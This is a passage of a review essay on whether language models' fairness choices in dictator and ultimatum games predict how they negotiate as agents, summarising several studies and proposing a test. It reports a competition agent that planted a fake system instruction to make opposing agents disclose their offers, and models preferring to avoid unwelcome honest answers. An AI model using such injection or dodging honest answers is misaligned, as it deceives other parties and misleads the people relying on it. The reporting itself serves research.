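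None of the three dilemmas was an ultimatum game, and no partner could veto a proposal. Because the partners were scripted, the models also didn't have to guess what the other player would do, which is most of a proposer's difficulty. The results are good evidence that dictator-style choices can mislead about cooperation, but whether these choices predict bargaining behaviour remains untested.

### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

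A model might also put more effort into tasks that lead to outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving the lives of people from a particular country. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a larger difference in utility meaning a more predictable choice. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

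The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority chose the winner.

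If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the first entry should have won clearly more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, ignoring ties. The table shows how often it won and the results of three other comparisons that tested whether the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
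| Urges the model to do its best | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their essays. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing helped. The models could write better essays, and the judges could clearly detect the improvement. The promised outcome did have some effect, because the models wrote worse essays when it was harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Developers train models to avoid assisting harm, so this effect may have little to do with the rankings.

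Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a model has anything like a desire. This is reasonable for the outcomes and tasks they tested, but they did not test the largest commercial models. They also did not compare the models with human writers, and a person who would rather save pandas than lower a tax might not write a better translation to help the pandas.

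Effort is also a demanding test of a fairness preference, because such a preference would more naturally affect the division a model recommends than how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. A model that always splits money equally might therefore recommend equal splits to its users without working harder to achieve them.

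### Choosing a task and then doing it

Bargaining games give a model nothing it can use. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used work instead of money, having 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was generally larger for more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the kind of text they produce when free to write anything. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The estimated effect is 310 points on the Elo scale used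 in chess, which implies that models would choose an otherwise identical question without an unwelcome honest answer about 86% of the time.

Choices that determine what a model does next are stronger signs of a consistent tendency than stated rankings. The results also depend on the kind of choice, as the typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for questions but only 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks from different industries. Several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for this.

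Their experiment suggests that tedious work would be a better thing to divide in a dictator game, though it doesn't establish that such work burdens a model. A researcher could ask a model to split the sorting of 100 words between itself and another agent, and then make it sort its share. An equal split would at least commit the model to sorting 50 words, a task that models tend to avoid. The experiments on tasks did not include a second party, so they do not show how a model would weigh its own tedious work against someone else's.

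### Stated principles and particular cases

Asking a model about its principles is easier than having it play a game. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now superseded, endorsed in general with their choices in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and a set of scenarios for each question. Their main measure, deviation, is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases and follows it in 70% of scenarios has a deviation of 0.3.

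Across all topics, the average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. On equality and fairness, it was smaller, at 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini. The fairness figures come from only five general questions, on which GPT-4.1's deviations ranged from 0.10 to 0.43. On reciprocity, how one responds to kind or unkind treatment, the deviation was 0.29 for Gemini and 0.62 for GPT-4.1. Reciprocity matters in the ultimatum game if people reject offers because of the proposer's intentions.

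Some of the deviations may not be inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. Gu and colleagues then described a colleague who contributed 5% less than others and insisted on equal bonuses. When asked about his motive, the model chose the answer that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's place, it chose the answer that performance is hard to measure. Neither answer contradicts the principle about pay, because both questions are about motives, although the difference between the answers looks like self-serving reasoning.

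Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the scenarios are hypothetical and so don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense. The same objection applies to nearly all the bargaining games in this literature. Gu and colleagues' results are best read as a comparison between general and specific questions.

The size of such gaps also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Gu and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, once from a model's direct comparisons of the values (the stated ranking) and once from its choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas (the revealed ranking). They measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation.

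When models had to choose every time, the correlation between their answers to direct comparisons and to dilemmas varied widely from model to model. It rose markedly when the direct comparisons also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

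The scoring partly explains this, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking the values. When models could answer neutrally in the direct comparisons, this removed their weak opinions, and the strong ones that remained predicted choices better. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero in that condition is therefore not evidence that the models act against their values. It may mean that they have no firm order among the values when a case is complicated.

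Telling the models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas did not reliably bring their choices closer to those rankings. The correlation rose for a few small models, fell for many others, and fell consistently for the Claude models. Putting a list of a bargaining agent's values in its system prompt may therefore not make it consistent, although a list of 16 values is much harder to apply than an instruction to care about equality.

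Bargaining games also force an answer. Researchers could add a neutral option and report how often models use it, so that a weak preference isn't mistaken for a firm one.

### Efficiency before equality

A model may also have to divide things among other people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on ten problems from an earlier study with human participants. In each problem, the model had to choose the fairest way to divide several goods, sometimes with money as well, among people who valued the goods differently. They gave each model every problem 100 times.

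One of their examples shows how ideas of fairness can conflict. Person 1 values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The goods cannot be split, but some may go unused.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35 and 35 | Perfect equality |
| First good | Second good | 45 and 40 | Nobody prefers the other's goods |
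| First good | Second and third goods | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80 and 40 | The largest total |

The allocation in the second row is "envy-free", meaning that neither person prefers what the other has. This sense of envy is different from the envy parameter in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. In the first row, the two people are equally well off, but person 1 would rather have person 2's good.

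People often favoured equality, but in the problems without money, the models chose the most equal allocation only when it was also envy-free. They often chose envy-free allocations when these conflicted with equality, and Claude did so more often than people did. In problems with money, every model except GPT-4o generally put efficiency ahead of fairness. If the prompt did not ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total.

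This is mostly compatible with the equal splits that many models make in dictator games, despite the apparent conflict. The sum in a dictator game is fixed, so an equal split doesn't reduce the total, and it is also envy-free. A model that prioritised the total and favoured equality only when totals were tied would still give away half every time.

The same reasoning helps interpret the short tests in Abels and colleagues' experiment. A player who weighs both payoffs equally and gives no weight to the gap between them wants only the largest total. In a dictator game with a fixed sum, she would be indifferent between all divisions, so even a slight habit of saying "half" would determine her answer.

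The problems that include money are harder to reconcile with this account. Suppose the planner in the example also had 40 units of money to hand out. Giving it all to person 2 would turn 80 and 40 into 80 and 80. The total is the same however the money is divided, so equality doesn't reduce it here either, yet only GPT-4o made good use of money to reduce inequality. The other models may have given little weight to equality, or they may not have found the allocation that achieves it.

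There is some evidence that models failed to propose equal allocations because such allocations were hard to find. When Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of allocations, GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose the equal one. Finding a good allocation without a menu is difficult because three people and six goods, any of which may go unused, allow 4,096 possibilities. Splitting $10 in a dictator game, by contrast, requires almost no calculation. Claude's failure to propose equal allocations is therefore weak evidence that it valued efficiency more than equality.

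The menu did not have the same effect on Llama and Gemini, so difficulty does not fully explain the answers of all four models. The models' answers also changed when the prompt made them one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly. A model's judgment as an impartial planner may therefore be a poor guide to its offers as a player.

Still, GPT-4o also tended to favor the larger total when it was a player, in Horton and colleagues' two-option dictator games.

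## Whether game choices predict how deployed agents bargain

People and companies have begun to let language models negotiate for them, so it would be useful to know whether a model's choices in an ultimatum or dictator game predict the deals it makes. Abels and colleagues found large differences even between laboratory tests. Three large experiments with negotiating agents come closer to real use, but none also had its models play a bargaining game, so they can't show whether game choices and deals are correlated. Their results suggest why the link may be weak.

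### What changes outside the game

Suppose an agent is selling a used bicycle for its principal, the person it acts for. The principal won't sell for less than $60, and the buyer won't pay more than $100. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and they call the $40 between them the surplus. A price of $80 splits the surplus equally, like an offer of half in the ultimatum game.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. Each knows only its own limit, whereas both players in an ultimatum game know the sum being divided. A seller with a guilt parameter (β) above 0.5 would choose $80, the equal split, if it knew both limits and could set the price. If it thinks the buyer would pay $140, it mistakes $100 for the equal split and takes the whole surplus. A selfish seller that thinks the buyer would pay only $80 asks for $80 and looks fair. Like an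 ultimatum offer, the price depends on the model's beliefs as well as its preferences.

Outside options, meaning deals available elsewhere, also matter, and a responder in the ultimatum game has none. If somebody else has offered $76 for the bicycle, the seller has no reason to take less, and the midpoint between $76 and $100 is $88. An observer who knew only the seller's $60 limit would think a price of $88 gave the seller 70% of the surplus. Models may also ignore their alternatives. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted to changes in bargaining power, while four models kept making offers near the ends of the possible range whatever their leverage. An extreme offer from such a model may be a bargaining habit that reveals little about its attitude to fairness.

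Unlike an ultimatum proposer, a negotiator exchanges many messages and can change its price. A seller that opens at $150 and comes down to $80 reaches the same split as one that asks for $80 and refuses to move. Treating their opening prices as ultimatum offers would make the first seller seem greedier than the second.

Instructions can override a model's preference altogether. A model that gives away half as a dictator may still hold out for the highest price if its principal wants that, and a model that gives nothing may make a generous offer for a principal who wants to be nice to a friend. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, some offers changed a great deal just because the model was advising a user. Agents also break their instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Someone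 who saw only the price might mistake this error for generosity towards the seller.

Finally, opponents differ in skill, so two agents with the same attitude to fairness can end up with very different shares.

### Skill and the division of the surplus

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured these shares in 15,000 simulated negotiations among five models, all since superseded. Yale almost certainly promoted this paper in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The notice doesn't name the paper, but it describes the same number of negotiations among five leading models, and most of the paper's team works at Yale.

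The agents bargained over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each agent had a private reservation price. The seller posted an asking price, and the buyer and seller then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could write freely in messages but had to make binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers could tell which prices were real offers.

Every model bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller, over the same 600 items. For 400 items, the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's. For the other 200, no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have made no deal.

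If *b* is the buyer's limit, *s* the seller's limit and *p* the price, the buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). If the bicycle sells for $90, the buyer gets 25% and the seller 75%. The table gives each model's average share in completed deals and how often it reached a deal when one was possible.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
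|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

Every model took a share 14 to 33 percentage points larger as a seller than as a buyer. The seller names the first price, which gives it an advantage. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 67.7%. Two copies of one model presumably have the same attitude to fairness, so this uneven split must come from their roles.

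When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the seller got 51.5% of the surplus. A preference for equality could explain this, but so could cautious opening prices. As a seller, DeepSeek-V3 opened at about twice its limit on average, while o3 opened at about three times its limit and then made large concessions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results fit weak bargaining better than generosity. As a buyer, it gave up three quarters of the surplus, more than any other buyer, but it also conceded fastest and reached the fewest deals. As a seller, it kept more than half. Its share as a buyer rose from 17% at its lowest limit to 30% at its highest, perhaps because a wider range of acceptable prices left more room for mistakes.

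Some concessions that looked generous were plainly errors. When GPT-4.1 was selling to o3 and no deal could satisfy both sides, it sold below its own minimum price 11.5% of the time.

The system prompt told every agent to maximise its own gain and recommended tactics such as an aggressive opening offer, which could have overridden any preference for equal splits. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well these models bargain for a principal who wants the most money, but weak evidence of how they would divide the surplus if left to choose.

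### A marketplace with real goods

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran among its employees in December 2025. The company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

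Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The volunteers exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed runs, volunteers completed about two more deals each with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both price differences were statistically significant, and they are large for a market with a median price of $12.

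These estimates may include more than haggling skill, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better trading partners. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap needs more caution than the estimates. It is more than twice the estimated effect of having Opus as a buyer, probably because the two groups bought different items.

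The volunteers hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

The average could be near 4 even if individual deals seemed unfair. If the scale ran from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", Haiku's overpayments as a buyer and its low prices as a seller could cancel out. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would show whether they did.

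Aggressive instructions had little measurable effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more, which was also not significant.

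The buyers' result is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Volunteers also chose their own instructions, so the aggressive ones may have differed in other ways.

Project Deal provides good evidence that a more capable agent can get better prices without its principal or the other side noticing. It can't show whether Opus cares less about fairness than Haiku does, because either greater bargaining skill or less concern for the other side would lead an agent to sell for more and buy for less.

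A dictator game might reveal little about how agents bargain in such a market. Opus 4.5 is probably the model that gave away only 4% in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game. Their prompt encouraged low offers, but the result still contrasts sharply with the balanced ratings in Project Deal. An agent that would keep almost everything as a dictator can reach a fair price when its opponent can refuse.

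### Warm and ruthless instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which every agent used GPT-4o mini and only the instructions differed. People from dozens of countries wrote the instructions and tested them in practice negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price, but the contract and the job offer had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

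The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version in the journal *PNAS* covers more than 180,000, according to a GlobeNewswire press release (2026).

Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth by having another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100. Warm instructions told an agent to be friendly and sympathetic and to show a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. One of the researchers rated a sample of the instructions to check the scores. Each set also received a score for dominance, and a regression estimated how each score separately related to the results. The scores describe what people asked for rather than the model's own preferences.

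Warm agents reached deals more often in both kinds of negotiation, and they earned more points overall when they negotiated several terms. But among completed deals, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more.

These findings are compatible because an agent earns nothing from a deal it doesn't make. Suppose a ruthless agent takes 70% of the surplus when it reaches a deal, but reaches one in only 40% of its negotiations. On average, it earns 28% of the available surplus. A warm agent that takes 50% and reaches a deal 80% of the time earns 40%. An analyst who looked only at completed deals would wrongly conclude that the ruthless agent did better.

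An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. It was instructed to build rapport and listen actively, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. Friendly language is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants an equal split.

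Warmth might matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that someone in that position may keep negotiating even with a cold or disrespectful agent. Participants in the competition also wrote their own instructions, so warmth was not randomly assigned, and those who wrote warm instructions may have been better negotiators in general.

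All the agents used GPT-4o mini, so a single estimate of that model's envy and guilt could not have predicted which agents would do well. One successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one, and promised that the agent wouldn't see their answers. Opponents that complied lost bargaining power for reasons unrelated to generosity.

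*Agentic Interactions* also found large differences between people's agents. People in its experimental marketplace wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. An agent's designer often affected the results more than the information or code that agents shared.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, but participants in the two studies gave different kinds of instructions. Anthropic's volunteers mentioned a negotiating style during an interview that lasted less than ten minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues' participants wrote and tested a whole strategy, sometimes with detailed preparation or tricks. A request to "negotiate hard" may add little to what a capable model already does for its principal.

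Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that 201 employees took part in Anthropic's later experiment with books. Ruthless instructions improved results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing Haiku with Opus improved them six times as much.

### What principals want

A person who gives away half in a dictator game gives up her own money, whereas an agent that does the same when bargaining for a principal gives up the principal's. If the bicycle's seller could get $95 but the seller's agent settles for $80 because it prefers equal splits, the seller loses $15. Whether that preference is a fault depends on what the seller wanted.

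In the book experiment, each participant gave an agent a ranked list of books, and the agents traded with one another. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their principal wanted less so that everyone would get one. Some principals would approve of this, but others would feel badly represented.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked which divisions people consider appropriate when a model acts for somebody. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half judged a human dictator, and half judged a model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched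 the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the social norm as they saw it.

An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. People rated the model's choice lower than the same choice by a human for every split that gave the recipient £7 or less, so delegating the decision did not make selfishness more acceptable. For the equal split, the difference was about 0.2.

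In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They considered a refusal by a model acting for a person about as appropriate as a refusal by the person herself. They found it more appropriate for a human to refuse an offer from a model than the same offer from another human, but this difference was clear only for offers of more than half the total.

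An agent that offers half and refuses unfair offers therefore follows the norm that most people recognise, but people may not want such an agent for themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou compare this to self-driving cars. People agree that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save more lives, but they don't want to own one that would. Participants also earned their bonus by predicting other people's answers, which may differ from what they would privately tell their own agents.

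People want different things from the agents that bargain for them. In Project Deal, one volunteer wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent with a fixed preference for equal splits would serve the first volunteer better than the second.

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this problem. Two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes. NDTV Profit's summary says that Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company is considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, how the agent should judge whether other agents are reliable, and whether to use digitally signed documents that state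 the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Colliander notes that Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, and these plans may change.

If agents adopt such rules, their deals may depend less on the preferences a dictator game measures. Similarly, a lawyer's personal generosity matters less when a client sets the goal and professional rules limit the tactics.

### A direct test

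The closest comparison comes from two models that were tested in separate dictator game and negotiation experiments. DeepSeek-V3 gave away more than people did in Wang and colleagues' dictator game and took the smallest share as a seller in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away 24% in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game and took 72.6% as a seller. Generosity might have carried over from the games to the negotiations, but two models are too few to establish a correlation, the dictator games used different prompts, and Gemini may just be the better negotiator.

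A proper test would put the same versions of many models through both settings:

1. **Measure the preferences.** Each model plays the modified dictator game that Blanco and colleagues used to estimate β, and responds to a range of actual ultimatum offers. It does both for itself and for a principal, with several wordings.
2. **Run the negotiations.** Each model buys and sells goods with assigned reservation prices against the same set of opponents, some strong and some weak. The researchers vary the outside options. In half of the negotiations, both agents know both limits, so they don't have to guess the size of the surplus.
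3. **Vary the instructions.** In some negotiations, the principal asks for the best possible price. In others, the principal asks for a fair price, or states a limit and no other goal.
4. **Compare each model with itself.** The researchers subtract its share of the surplus when it has only a limit from its share when it must get the best price. This difference is what the model gives up when nobody tells it to maximise.

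The last step separates generosity from skill. Suppose model A takes 70% of the surplus when the principal wants the best price and 55% with no stated goal, while model B takes 50% and 48%. Model A gives up 15 points when no goal is stated and model B gives up 2, so A is more generous by this measure, even though it ends up with more in both cases. If dictator games predict negotiations, models with a higher β should give up more. The request for a fair price provides a check, because a model that can't find an equal split when asked for one may be giving up surplus by mistake.

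Negotiations with known limits would also test the measure of envy. An agent that receives an offer in the last round and has no outside option is effectively playing an ultimatum game, so the model's minimum acceptable share should predict which offers it refuses.

Researchers should record every offer as well as the final price, because similar results can come from different behaviour. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several models in bargaining among more than two players. The people and the models earned similar total gains but used different trading strategies.

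Such a test would need many models. If ten models produced a correlation of 0.5 between β and the surplus they gave up, the 95% interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86, which includes zero. With thirty models, it would run from 0.17 to 0.73. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods and so are not independent observations.
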